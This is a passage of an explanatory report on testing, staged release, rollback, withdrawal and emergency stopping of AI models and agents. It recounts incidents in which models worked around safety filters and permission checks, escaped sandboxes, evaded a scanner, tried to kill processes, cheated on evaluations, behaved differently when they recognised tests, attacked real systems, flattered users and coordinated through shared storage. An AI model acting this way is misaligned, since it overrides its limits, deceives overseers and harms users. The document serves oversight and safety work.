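The same formula gives the chance of missing a known fault. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it were then released and used 10 million times a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day. Anthropic found faults this rare when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. The model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and started helper agents with those checks disabled. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs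 Anthropic monitored.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers write 30 scenarios and reword each one 100 times, they run 3,000 trials. But if the wording makes no difference to the result, only 30 of those trials are independent, and the bound rises to about 10%. The bound doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because attackers choose the inputs most likely to make the model fail.

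### Release thresholds, and who decides

Three companies have written policies that link test results to release decisions. All three set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, not for everyday failures, so a model that deletes a customer's files can still satisfy them. The table summarizes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the company applied it in September 2026, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

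| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | CB-1: helps people with basic training make a known weapon. CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed for a new one | High: helps novices create a known threat. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one | Helps people with modest resources enough to cause severe additional harm |
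| AI research | Can replace research staff, or doubles the pace of development for a sustained period | Critical: fully automated research, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 | Progress well above its historical rate, or full automation of a research team |
| After a crossing | Matching safeguards and a published risk assessment | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, which the company must approve before public release |

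Anthropic and OpenAI have similar weapons thresholds, and each company can release a model that crosses the first threshold if its safeguards are good enough. The thresholds for AI research are harder to apply. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz disputed that decision, citing an estimate published days earlier by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is too close to the threshold, and its range extends too far past it, to show whether the threshold was crossed. The decision then depends on whether the company must show that the threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't, and the second rule is sounder for a safety gate. Better measurements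 may not arrive soon. In METR's November review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

Each company's own management makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided, but before going ahead they had to send the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body approves the safety case. An employee who objects to a release can therefore appeal to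 someone, but that person is usually also responsible for the company's commercial success. The process would be stronger if a named safety reviewer could hold a release until the board had answered the objection in writing.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and gave a limited group of staff monitored access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what the company's pre-release tests missed.

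In one case, the model was competing on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent about an hour finding a way out and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and worked around a scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

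OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over longer runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, since a series of steps can break a rule even when each looks acceptable. OpenAI tested these changes by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to end every process it could on a shared machine, and only a timeout prevented the command from running. OpenAI then restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account.

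Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but argued that the monitor catches attempts to get around restrictions without removing the model's tendency to make them. A more capable model may also learn to avoid the monitor. The criticism is only partly right, because OpenAI also retrained the model, but OpenAI published more evidence about catching bad actions than about reducing them. The replay was also too small to support much confidence. Even after 100 clean replays, the failure rate could still be 3%, and these replays were not clean. OpenAI also notes that the model may not repeat in a replay what it did the first time.

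### Models that cheat or recognise a test

A model can also distort a measurement by cheating. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had examined with the same setup, including attempts to extract hidden answers. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (95% range 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were left out. METR considered none of these figures robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research.

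A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity for recognition that it doesn't voice. Reviewers score how much a sense of being tested appears to shape the model's behaviour. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of the transcripts in its behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how, or how much, recognition changes the model's behaviour.

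If a model can recognise tests, an audit may understate how often it misbehaves, which matters for a release decision. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of its tests, the audit will show a rate of 0.57%, a little over half the true figure. If it recognised every test, the audit would find no misbehaviour. Developers could estimate the effect by running each scenario twice, once with the signs of a test removed, and comparing the results.

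Recognition does not seem to explain all of Anthropic's recent progress. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same recognition scores, yet Opus 5.5 left the weakened sandbox about a sixth as often. The two figures come from different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive. METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour and was willing to report it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

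### Why tests need isolation

Tests of dangerous capabilities are dangerous because they combine a capable model with reduced safeguards and an instruction to attack something. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests. On 23 July, it found transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April. They involved three models running without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic normally adds for customers.

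A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation with no connection. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code, and that Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Telling a model it is offline does not disconnect it, so testers should try to reach an outside address from the test machine before each run, and cancel the run if they succeed.

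A capable model may find a way out of a sandbox that was closed at the start. OpenAI's long-running model was only taking part in a research benchmark when it left its sandbox to post on GitHub. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

Cutting a test off from the internet makes it safer but less realistic, since many agents will work on the open web after release. Simulated websites are a partial substitute, though they may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic has also built a filter that detects attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A search of other recent tests found that models had used several faulty sandbox settings, but none of these cases had compromised an outside system.

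### The case for outside evaluators

Anthropic runs most of its tests itself, and every large developer has a commercial reason to interpret ambiguous results favorably. For example, the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol could be 11 hours or 270, depending on one choice in the scoring. An evaluator with no product to sell has less reason to prefer the convenient interpretation. Outsiders can check a company's reasoning as well as its scores. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version the following month.

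So far, developers have set restrictive terms for outside evaluators. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access through the ordinary programming interface. It worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but METR warned the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

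Developers have reason to be cautious about outside testers, who often need a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and each new group with access is another possible source of leaks. The Next Web reports that all the July cases at Anthropic came from tests built by the same outside partner. But the fault was in the partner's network connection, and the remedy is to hold partners to the same isolation rules as the developer's own staff. Testers who use a model through an interface can't copy its weights. In 2025 even two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, tested each other's models this way, and Anthropic says each company relaxed some of its outer filters so that the other's tests could run.

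Delay is a harder problem. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, and a two-week outside test would take up most of those three weeks if it began only when the model was finished. Evaluators could start earlier, on versions saved during training, and repeat only the most important tests on the final one. Developers have accepted delay for other reasons, as when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

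In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to it. Evaluators who work on the developer's own machines can test the model without taking it elsewhere and can follow it through training. They could also examine the developer's internal monitoring, which METR says is impossible in a traditional test before release. Their independence would depend on the contract, above all on whether they could publish an unfavourable conclusion without the company's consent.

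## Releasing in stages, rolling back and withdrawing a model

A model that fails seriously once in 100,000 uses has a 97% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, and a busy service can reach 100,000 uses in less than a minute. Developers therefore release a new version to users in stages, so that a fault the tests missed harms few people before someone notices it. Small changes need staged releases too. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's guide to running reliable services, reports that new programs and new settings trigger most of its incidents.

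### Four stages, with a condition for each

A release plan for a hosted model could look like this, with the periods and shares as examples:

| Stage | Condition for moving on | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use by staff | Two weeks of monitored work without a serious unwanted action | End staff access and halt running agents |
| Trusted customers | The safeguards withstand attack, and ordinary work still gets through | Close those customers' access |
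| 1% of public traffic | Failures no more frequent than with the old version, over a period set in advance | Send the 1% back to the old version |
| Everyone | None, but monitoring continues | Return every server to the old version |

As with test thresholds, the developer should write down each condition before the stage begins. It should also test each method of reversing the release before needing to use it.

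OpenAI's long-running model posted its results on GitHub while still at the first stage, so the company had only a small group of its own staff to cut off. GPT-5.6 reached the second stage on 26 June, when *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that a few trusted partners would get the model first, at the US government's request. The preview was meant to show whether the safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after the White House cleared it, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI objected to making government-approved access permanent because it keeps the best tools from everyone else, including the people who defend computer systems.

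### Exposure against speed of detection

Engineers call the third stage a canary release, after the birds miners used to detect gas. Google defines it as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time, then evaluating it. The rest of the service keeps running the old version and acts as the control group.

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests an hour, and the new version fails seriously once in 100,000 requests. Releasing it to everyone would cause 100 serious failures an hour, or 600 in six hours. Limiting the release to 1% of traffic would reduce that to one an hour, or six in six hours.

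The fault also takes longer to detect with the smaller share. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one reaches 95% after enough time for about three to occur on average, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound for clean tests. At an average of one failure an hour, that takes about three hours.

| Share of traffic | Failures an hour | Time for a 95% chance of at least one | Further failures during a six-hour response |
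|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 30 hours | 0.6 |
| 1% | 1 | 3 hours | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 18 minutes | 60 |
| 100% | 100 | 1.8 minutes | 600 |

This average of three is the same for every share, so a small share prevents harm mainly during the response, while staff work out what is wrong, decide what to do and switch versions. If the response took one minute, a full release would cause fewer than two further failures, so the canary would hardly help. If the response took six hours, the canary would prevent nearly 600 failures. Reducing the share to 0.1% would prevent only five or six more and add 27 hours of waiting, which is worthwhile only if each failure is very serious.

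Three hours is optimistic because it assumes staff learn of every failure. If they hear of one in ten, the 1% share takes 30 hours to give the same chance of a warning, and about 30 failures will have occurred by then. The old version probably fails sometimes too. Suppose its failure rate is one in 200,000, half that of the new version. In six hours, a 1% share would produce an average of three failures with the old version and six with the new, but the old version would have at least six by chance about 8% of the time. Over a full day, the averages are 12 and 24, and the old version would have 24 or more by chance on only about one day in 700. A full day also includes the busiest hours, and Google warns that some faults appear only under heavy load.

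Staff have to look at each version's figures separately. In Google's example, a new version that receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of its requests raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point. Google also advises running one canary at a time, since overlapping trials confuse the results. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 reached different parts of its traffic on different schedules, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The company took 34, 15 and 4 days to correct them. Anthropic has since promised that any change that might make the model less capable will go through a gradual rollout with "soak periods", in which the change stays at one stage for a while before going further.

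A canary can also miss a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that reached customers in August 2025, although the company normally tries changes on small groups first. One of them at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic's evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share of affected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

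About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of people, especially when agents make hundreds of requests per task. If a service sent each request to a new version with a probability of 1%, a task of 200 requests would have an 87% chance of using it at least once. Developers should instead send all requests from 1% of accounts to the new version, so that the trial reaches only those customers and no agent changes models halfway through a task.

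### What a rollback needs

To roll back a model, the developer needs an old version that still runs. The developer has to keep that version's weights, system prompt, filters and agent program, as listed in the signed manifest, and restore them together. Old weights and new filters may not have been tested together. For instance, a filter trained to read the new model's internal activity may not work on the old model.

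A rollback can also cause less obvious errors if the old version can't read data that the new version stored. Suppose the new version of the shop's agent records refunds in a new field that the old version doesn't read. After a rollback, the agent finds no record of yesterday's refunds and pays them again. The shop can avoid this by having the new version write to both the old and new fields while a rollback is still possible, and by testing the old version on data that the new one has written.

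A rollback also brings back any weakness that the new version fixed. The old release still has a valid signature, so an attacker might try to install it to exploit that weakness. The developer should keep a short list of versions that its servers will accept, and remove a version once it becomes unsafe to return to.

The developer must also know how long a rollback takes. Suppose the service runs on 1,000 servers and can convert 50 at a time. Each batch needs 20 minutes to finish its current work, load the old weights and pass a check, so the whole rollback takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If failures fall steadily from 100 an hour to none, about 333 occur during the rollback. At the 1% stage, only ten servers run the new version, so the rollback takes one 20-minute batch. Keeping the old version loaded on spare servers would cut the time to minutes, but having enough spares to handle all the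 traffic would double the hardware needed. Many developers could afford to keep some of the old servers running for the first few days of a full release, when a rollback is most likely.

Corrections can take much longer to reach other companies' platforms. Anthropic issued its correction for the misdirected requests on 4 September 2025. It reached all of Anthropic's platform and Google's cloud service by 16 September, and Amazon's by 18 September.

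### The GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fault that a trial with real users failed to catch. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million active users according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

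OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model on the basis of the positive results. A longer trial or one with more users would probably not have changed that decision, because the trial measured whether users approved of the model, and a model that seeks approval tends to do well on that measure.

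Staff watched early use for two days and could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version back before paying users. It is sensible to apply a quick partial fix before a slower complete one, provided the first doesn't become an excuse to delay the second.

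OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned an optional "alpha" stage for some releases, in which volunteers try the model and comment on it. Volunteers can describe faults that nobody had thought to measure.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same model at two stages at once. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was limited to members of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's filters passed requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous requests, but the UK AI Security Institute had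 made progress towards one in a brief trial.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and then with the Treasury Secretary.

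The two sides describe the next day differently in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Both models were still running at 5:21 p.m., when a letter arrived from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either one. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

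The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export rules can treat giving someone a controlled technology as an export to that person's country. It took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to find a way to check nationality. A developer can exclude a group of users quickly only if it already knows who is in it. Anthropic could have cut off a named company within minutes, but it had never needed to know its users' citizenship.

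Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the reported method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and revealed only minor, known weaknesses. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. Politico's reporting, as relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was that officials felt they had proof of a national security problem and that one called export controls a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself.

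Anthropic has the better evidence on the method that Amazon found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, that could produce the one working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took from attackers only what other models already offered. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and its first statement mentioned only the discovery of weaknesses, not the attack code.

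The government may have had other reasons. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. No filter on Fable 5 would have addressed that suspicion. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from the centre tested its old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government has published no technical finding that would settle the matter.

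The models came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to listed organisations, including their foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, which is understandable because the government could approve its users by name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

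Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. Its return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms was to follow.

Customers had no access to the models for more than two weeks. Anthropic's other models stayed available during that time, so a business that had already tested its agents on one of them could switch the same evening. The shop should keep a second model ready and test it separately on refunds, since a withdrawal may come without warning.

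### Weights that nobody can recall

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, it could not have withdrawn the model, and it would have given everyone the equivalent of Mythos 5.

The June withdrawal also illustrates the case for open release. Customers worldwide lost Fable 5 overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. A hospital running downloaded weights on its own machines would have kept its model. It could also keep its patients' data to itself, whereas Anthropic stores all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to help detect misuse. Researchers can also study published weights for years, examine the model's internal activity and report the results without the restrictions that METR accepted for Opus 5.5.

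The danger of releasing a model openly depends heavily on what people can already download. Publishing a model helps attackers little if a comparable one is available, and helps them most if it is the first open model with a dangerous capability. The case for open release is therefore strongest for models some way behind the leading ones.

Because the decision is permanent, the developer needs to go beyond the checks for a hosted release:

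- Test the most dangerous version that somebody else could make. Anyone with the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one on biology and cybersecurity as an attacker might, and judged that the result still fell short of its High threshold.
- Run the model as a hosted service first. Ninety days at 10 million requests an hour come to 21.6 billion requests, enough for a fault that occurs once in a billion to appear about 20 times. This reveals little about what attackers would do without the filters, so it can't replace the first check.
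- Leave a margin below the threshold. New tools and training methods can make the same weights more capable years later, when the developer can no longer change its mind. An ambiguous result may justify a limited hosted trial, but it should block publication.
- Have two people compare the hashes of the files with those of the tested version before the upload. An accidental publication is as permanent as a deliberate one.

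After publishing a model, the developer can still issue a repaired version, but if 100,000 people run the model and 70% of them install the repair, 30,000 faulty copies remain in use. The developer can also publish the faulty version's hash so that software that checks a list of blocked models won't load it. This protects only users who want the protection, because anyone who prefers the faulty version can turn the check off.

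## Where a running system can be halted, and in what order

Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't halt the actions that agents have already started with it. To halt a running agent, somebody also has to act on the programs and accounts around the model, and these usually belong to several companies.

Suppose a large company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Three copies of the agent program run on servers rented from a cloud provider and send the text of each invoice to a model on an AI developer's servers. When the model requests a payment, the program passes the request to a payment service, which queues it and sends the whole queue to the bank on the hour. The company, the cloud provider, the AI developer, the payment service and the bank each control part of this system, and none can halt all of it.

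### Six places to intervene

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent. They differ in who controls them, what keeps running after the halt, and who else loses service.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What halts | What keeps running | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | AI developer | New output, for one account or for all | The agent program, with the requests it already holds | Nobody, if the developer blocks a single account |
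| Interfaces to tools and services | The company using the agent | Actions through that tool | The model, the agent program and its other tools | Other programs that share the credential |
| The agent program's server | That company or its cloud provider | The copies on that server | The model, copies elsewhere and queued payments | Other programs on the server |
| The model's servers | AI developer | All answers from those servers | Agent programs, with requests already issued | Every customer those servers handle |
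| The processors | Chip maker or regulator; the data centre can disconnect them | Computing on those processors | Copies on other processors | Everyone who shares them |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | All equipment on that supply | Everything elsewhere | Every customer in the building |

The AI developer can block one customer's account within seconds, but that may not halt the customer's agent for long. The customer may have set its agent program to switch to a backup model and keep running whenever the first model stops responding. Anyone who asks the developer to cut off an agent should also turn off this automatic switching.

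Cutting off a tool has a similar weakness. Perez warns that the program may retry, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. If the payment service refuses the invoice agent, the agent may still have a browser logged in to the company's bank. The company therefore needs a list of every way the agent can move money, and has to block all of them.

Shutting down the agent program's server may not stop the agent, because cloud platforms commonly restart any program that ends unexpectedly, treating the exit as a crash. Staff have to tell the platform to run no copies of the program, and then look for copies on other machines.

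The AI developer controls both the model's output and the servers it runs on. Shutting down the servers is less selective than stopping the output because it cuts off every customer they handle, including those whose agents are working properly. Disconnecting a single processor may achieve too little, since a large service runs many copies of a model and sends requests to whichever are working. Governments have some power over processors through export controls, but Perez points out that these govern who may acquire the chips, not how the owner runs them. Some researchers propose processors that need renewed permission to keep working.

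An electricity company can't easily stop a data centre, because most have batteries and generators that take over when the supply fails. Somebody on site has to disconnect those too. Perez adds that a power cut may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

Perez's six places to halt a system don't include shared storage that agents can use to communicate, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep its 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. If staff halt one agent in such a group, another may continue its task, so staff should also close any store or message board that several agents can write to.

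### Matching the stop to the incident

Perez starts from the parts of the system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead starts from the incident and looks for the least disruptive stop that will end it. It divides the possible stops into levels, from hardware and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has an owner who can carry out the stop, with a choice of narrow or broad actions. For example, a network owner can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre owner can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

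Before anyone orders a stop, CSET would have them ask where the incident comes from, which action or combination of actions would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Applied to four incidents, the method might give these answers:

| Incident | Narrowest stop likely to work | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|
| A customer uses a hosted model to attack other companies | Block the customer's account | The same person returns through other accounts |
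| The invoice agent pays the wrong bank accounts | Revoke its payment credential and hold the queue | The agent has another route to the money |
| A new model version misbehaves for everyone | Return traffic to the old version | The old version has the same fault |
| An agent has left its sandbox, and nobody knows where it is running | Block its known addresses and credentials at several companies at once | It continues from other addresses |

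A narrow stop requires more information than a broad one, and that information takes time to collect. If an agent has escaped, the company that deployed it may not know, so Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping it will take a combination of broader measures and more coordination. Blocking network addresses is unreliable because an attacker can switch to another address, and the block may also cut off many innocent people who share the old one.

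The best compromise is to apply the narrow stop at once and decide in advance how long to wait before applying a broader one. If the invoice agent orders two payments a minute and the company takes five minutes to discover that a narrow stop has failed, the agent will have ordered ten more payments. That is acceptable if the company can still cancel them. For an agent that deletes customer records, five minutes may be far too long.

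In interim guidance, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations that they should always be able to "'pull the plug'" on an AI agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the guidance to 20 August 2026 and reports that formal guidance will replace it. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, ending the agent's process may not be enough, and the organisation also needs controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model.

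A company that pays for access to an AI model can block its agent program's connection to the model at its own firewall, even if the developer's support desk is closed. The block doesn't affect the developer's other customers.

The NCSC's other recommendations make it possible to stop one part of a system without stopping the rest. Each agent should have its own identity, not shared with staff or other systems. If the invoice agent shares an account with the payroll program, revoking that account also stops wages. With separate identities, staff who notice something odd can tell which agent did it and switch off only that one (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agency also wants organisations to separate the agent program, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible. If all three share one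 machine, staff can't shut down one without losing the others.

Credentials should be as short-lived as possible. Another option is a proxy, an intermediary program that adds the credential to each request so that the agent never holds a copy. A proxy also gives staff a single place to refuse the agent's requests.

The NCSC grades network access in four levels. At level 1 an agent can reach the whole internet, and at level 2 only approved destinations. At level 3 it can reach only the model's service, and at level 4 nothing outside its sandbox, where the model also runs. Heaton presents the levels as a check on security, but they also determine how precisely an organisation can stop an agent. At level 2, staff can cut off one service by deleting it from the approved list, but at level 1, without a list, they may have to cut the whole connection. At level 4 they also control the model, so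 they can stop it without another company's help. The invoice agent has to reach a payment service, so the strictest level it can use is level 2, unless a separate program passes on its payments.

Somebody must also be ready to use these controls. Under earlier NCSC guidance, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, organisations should decide before deployment who can stop an agent. The August advice suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and allowing nights and weekends only once the controls have proved effective. This is sensible and easy to follow, but in the incidents Perez studied, when nobody stopped an agent, the technical means to do so were usually missing.

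### Controlled and uncontrolled stops in industry

Several of these stops may be necessary at once, and their order can decide how much damage remains. Makers of industrial machines have dealt with this problem for decades. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies to robot arms:

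- Category 0 removes power immediately, and the machine comes to rest by itself.
- Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to rest in a controlled way, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and leaves the power on.

A machine can sometimes stop faster with the power on, because its motor needs electricity to brake. For example, if a heavy conveyor belt is moving at 2 metres a second when the power is cut, and friction slows it by 0.5 metres a second every second, it takes 4 seconds to stop and travels 4 metres. If its motor can brake it eight times as hard, it stops in half a second and travels 50 centimetres. Schneider Electric's *Definitions BDDA250D* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it runs down after losing power.

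A stop can also be too abrupt. Perez describes how an escalator normally makes a "glide stop", slowing over about a metre and a half so that riders keep their balance. The emergency button stops it at once and can throw them.

Makers choose a category by assessing each machine's risks. wenglor's *Stop Category* allows categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but rules out category 2, which is only for changing the machine's mode of operation. Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function* gives category 0 priority over the others and requires that resetting a stop not create a new hazard. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories and, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*, requires the machine to return to its initial state after a category 0 stop.

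The categories carry over to agents quite well. Ending the agent program's process without warning resembles category 0. Letting the agent finish or cancel its current step, then removing its credentials and shutting it down, resembles category 1. Many agent products have a pause button, which resembles category 2 because the agent keeps its credentials and can resume at any time. Pausing is useful for answering an agent's question or correcting its instructions, but is a poor emergency stop.

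Shutting down a chemical plant in the wrong order can be dangerous. Some reactions give off heat, which pumps carry away with cooling water. If an operator cuts power to the whole plant, the pumps stop but the reaction continues. The contents get hotter, which speeds up the reaction, and the vessel may burst or release toxic gas. The operator should first stop the flow of ingredients, keep the cooling running until the reaction dies down, and then switch off the pumps. A plant that moves to a safe state when it loses power does so because its designers decided beforehand which valves would close, which would open and how cooling would continue.

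Plants also have several layers of protection, starting with an operator who responds to an alarm, then an automatic shutdown system, then relief valves and strong walls. Perez notes that when an American court closes a workplace because of imminent danger, the law still lets in the people needed to shut it down safely. Staff who respond to a faulty agent sometimes forget to keep this kind of access open. If they disable every account in a panic, they may lock out the colleague who can cancel the agent's payments.

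### Stopping the invoice agent

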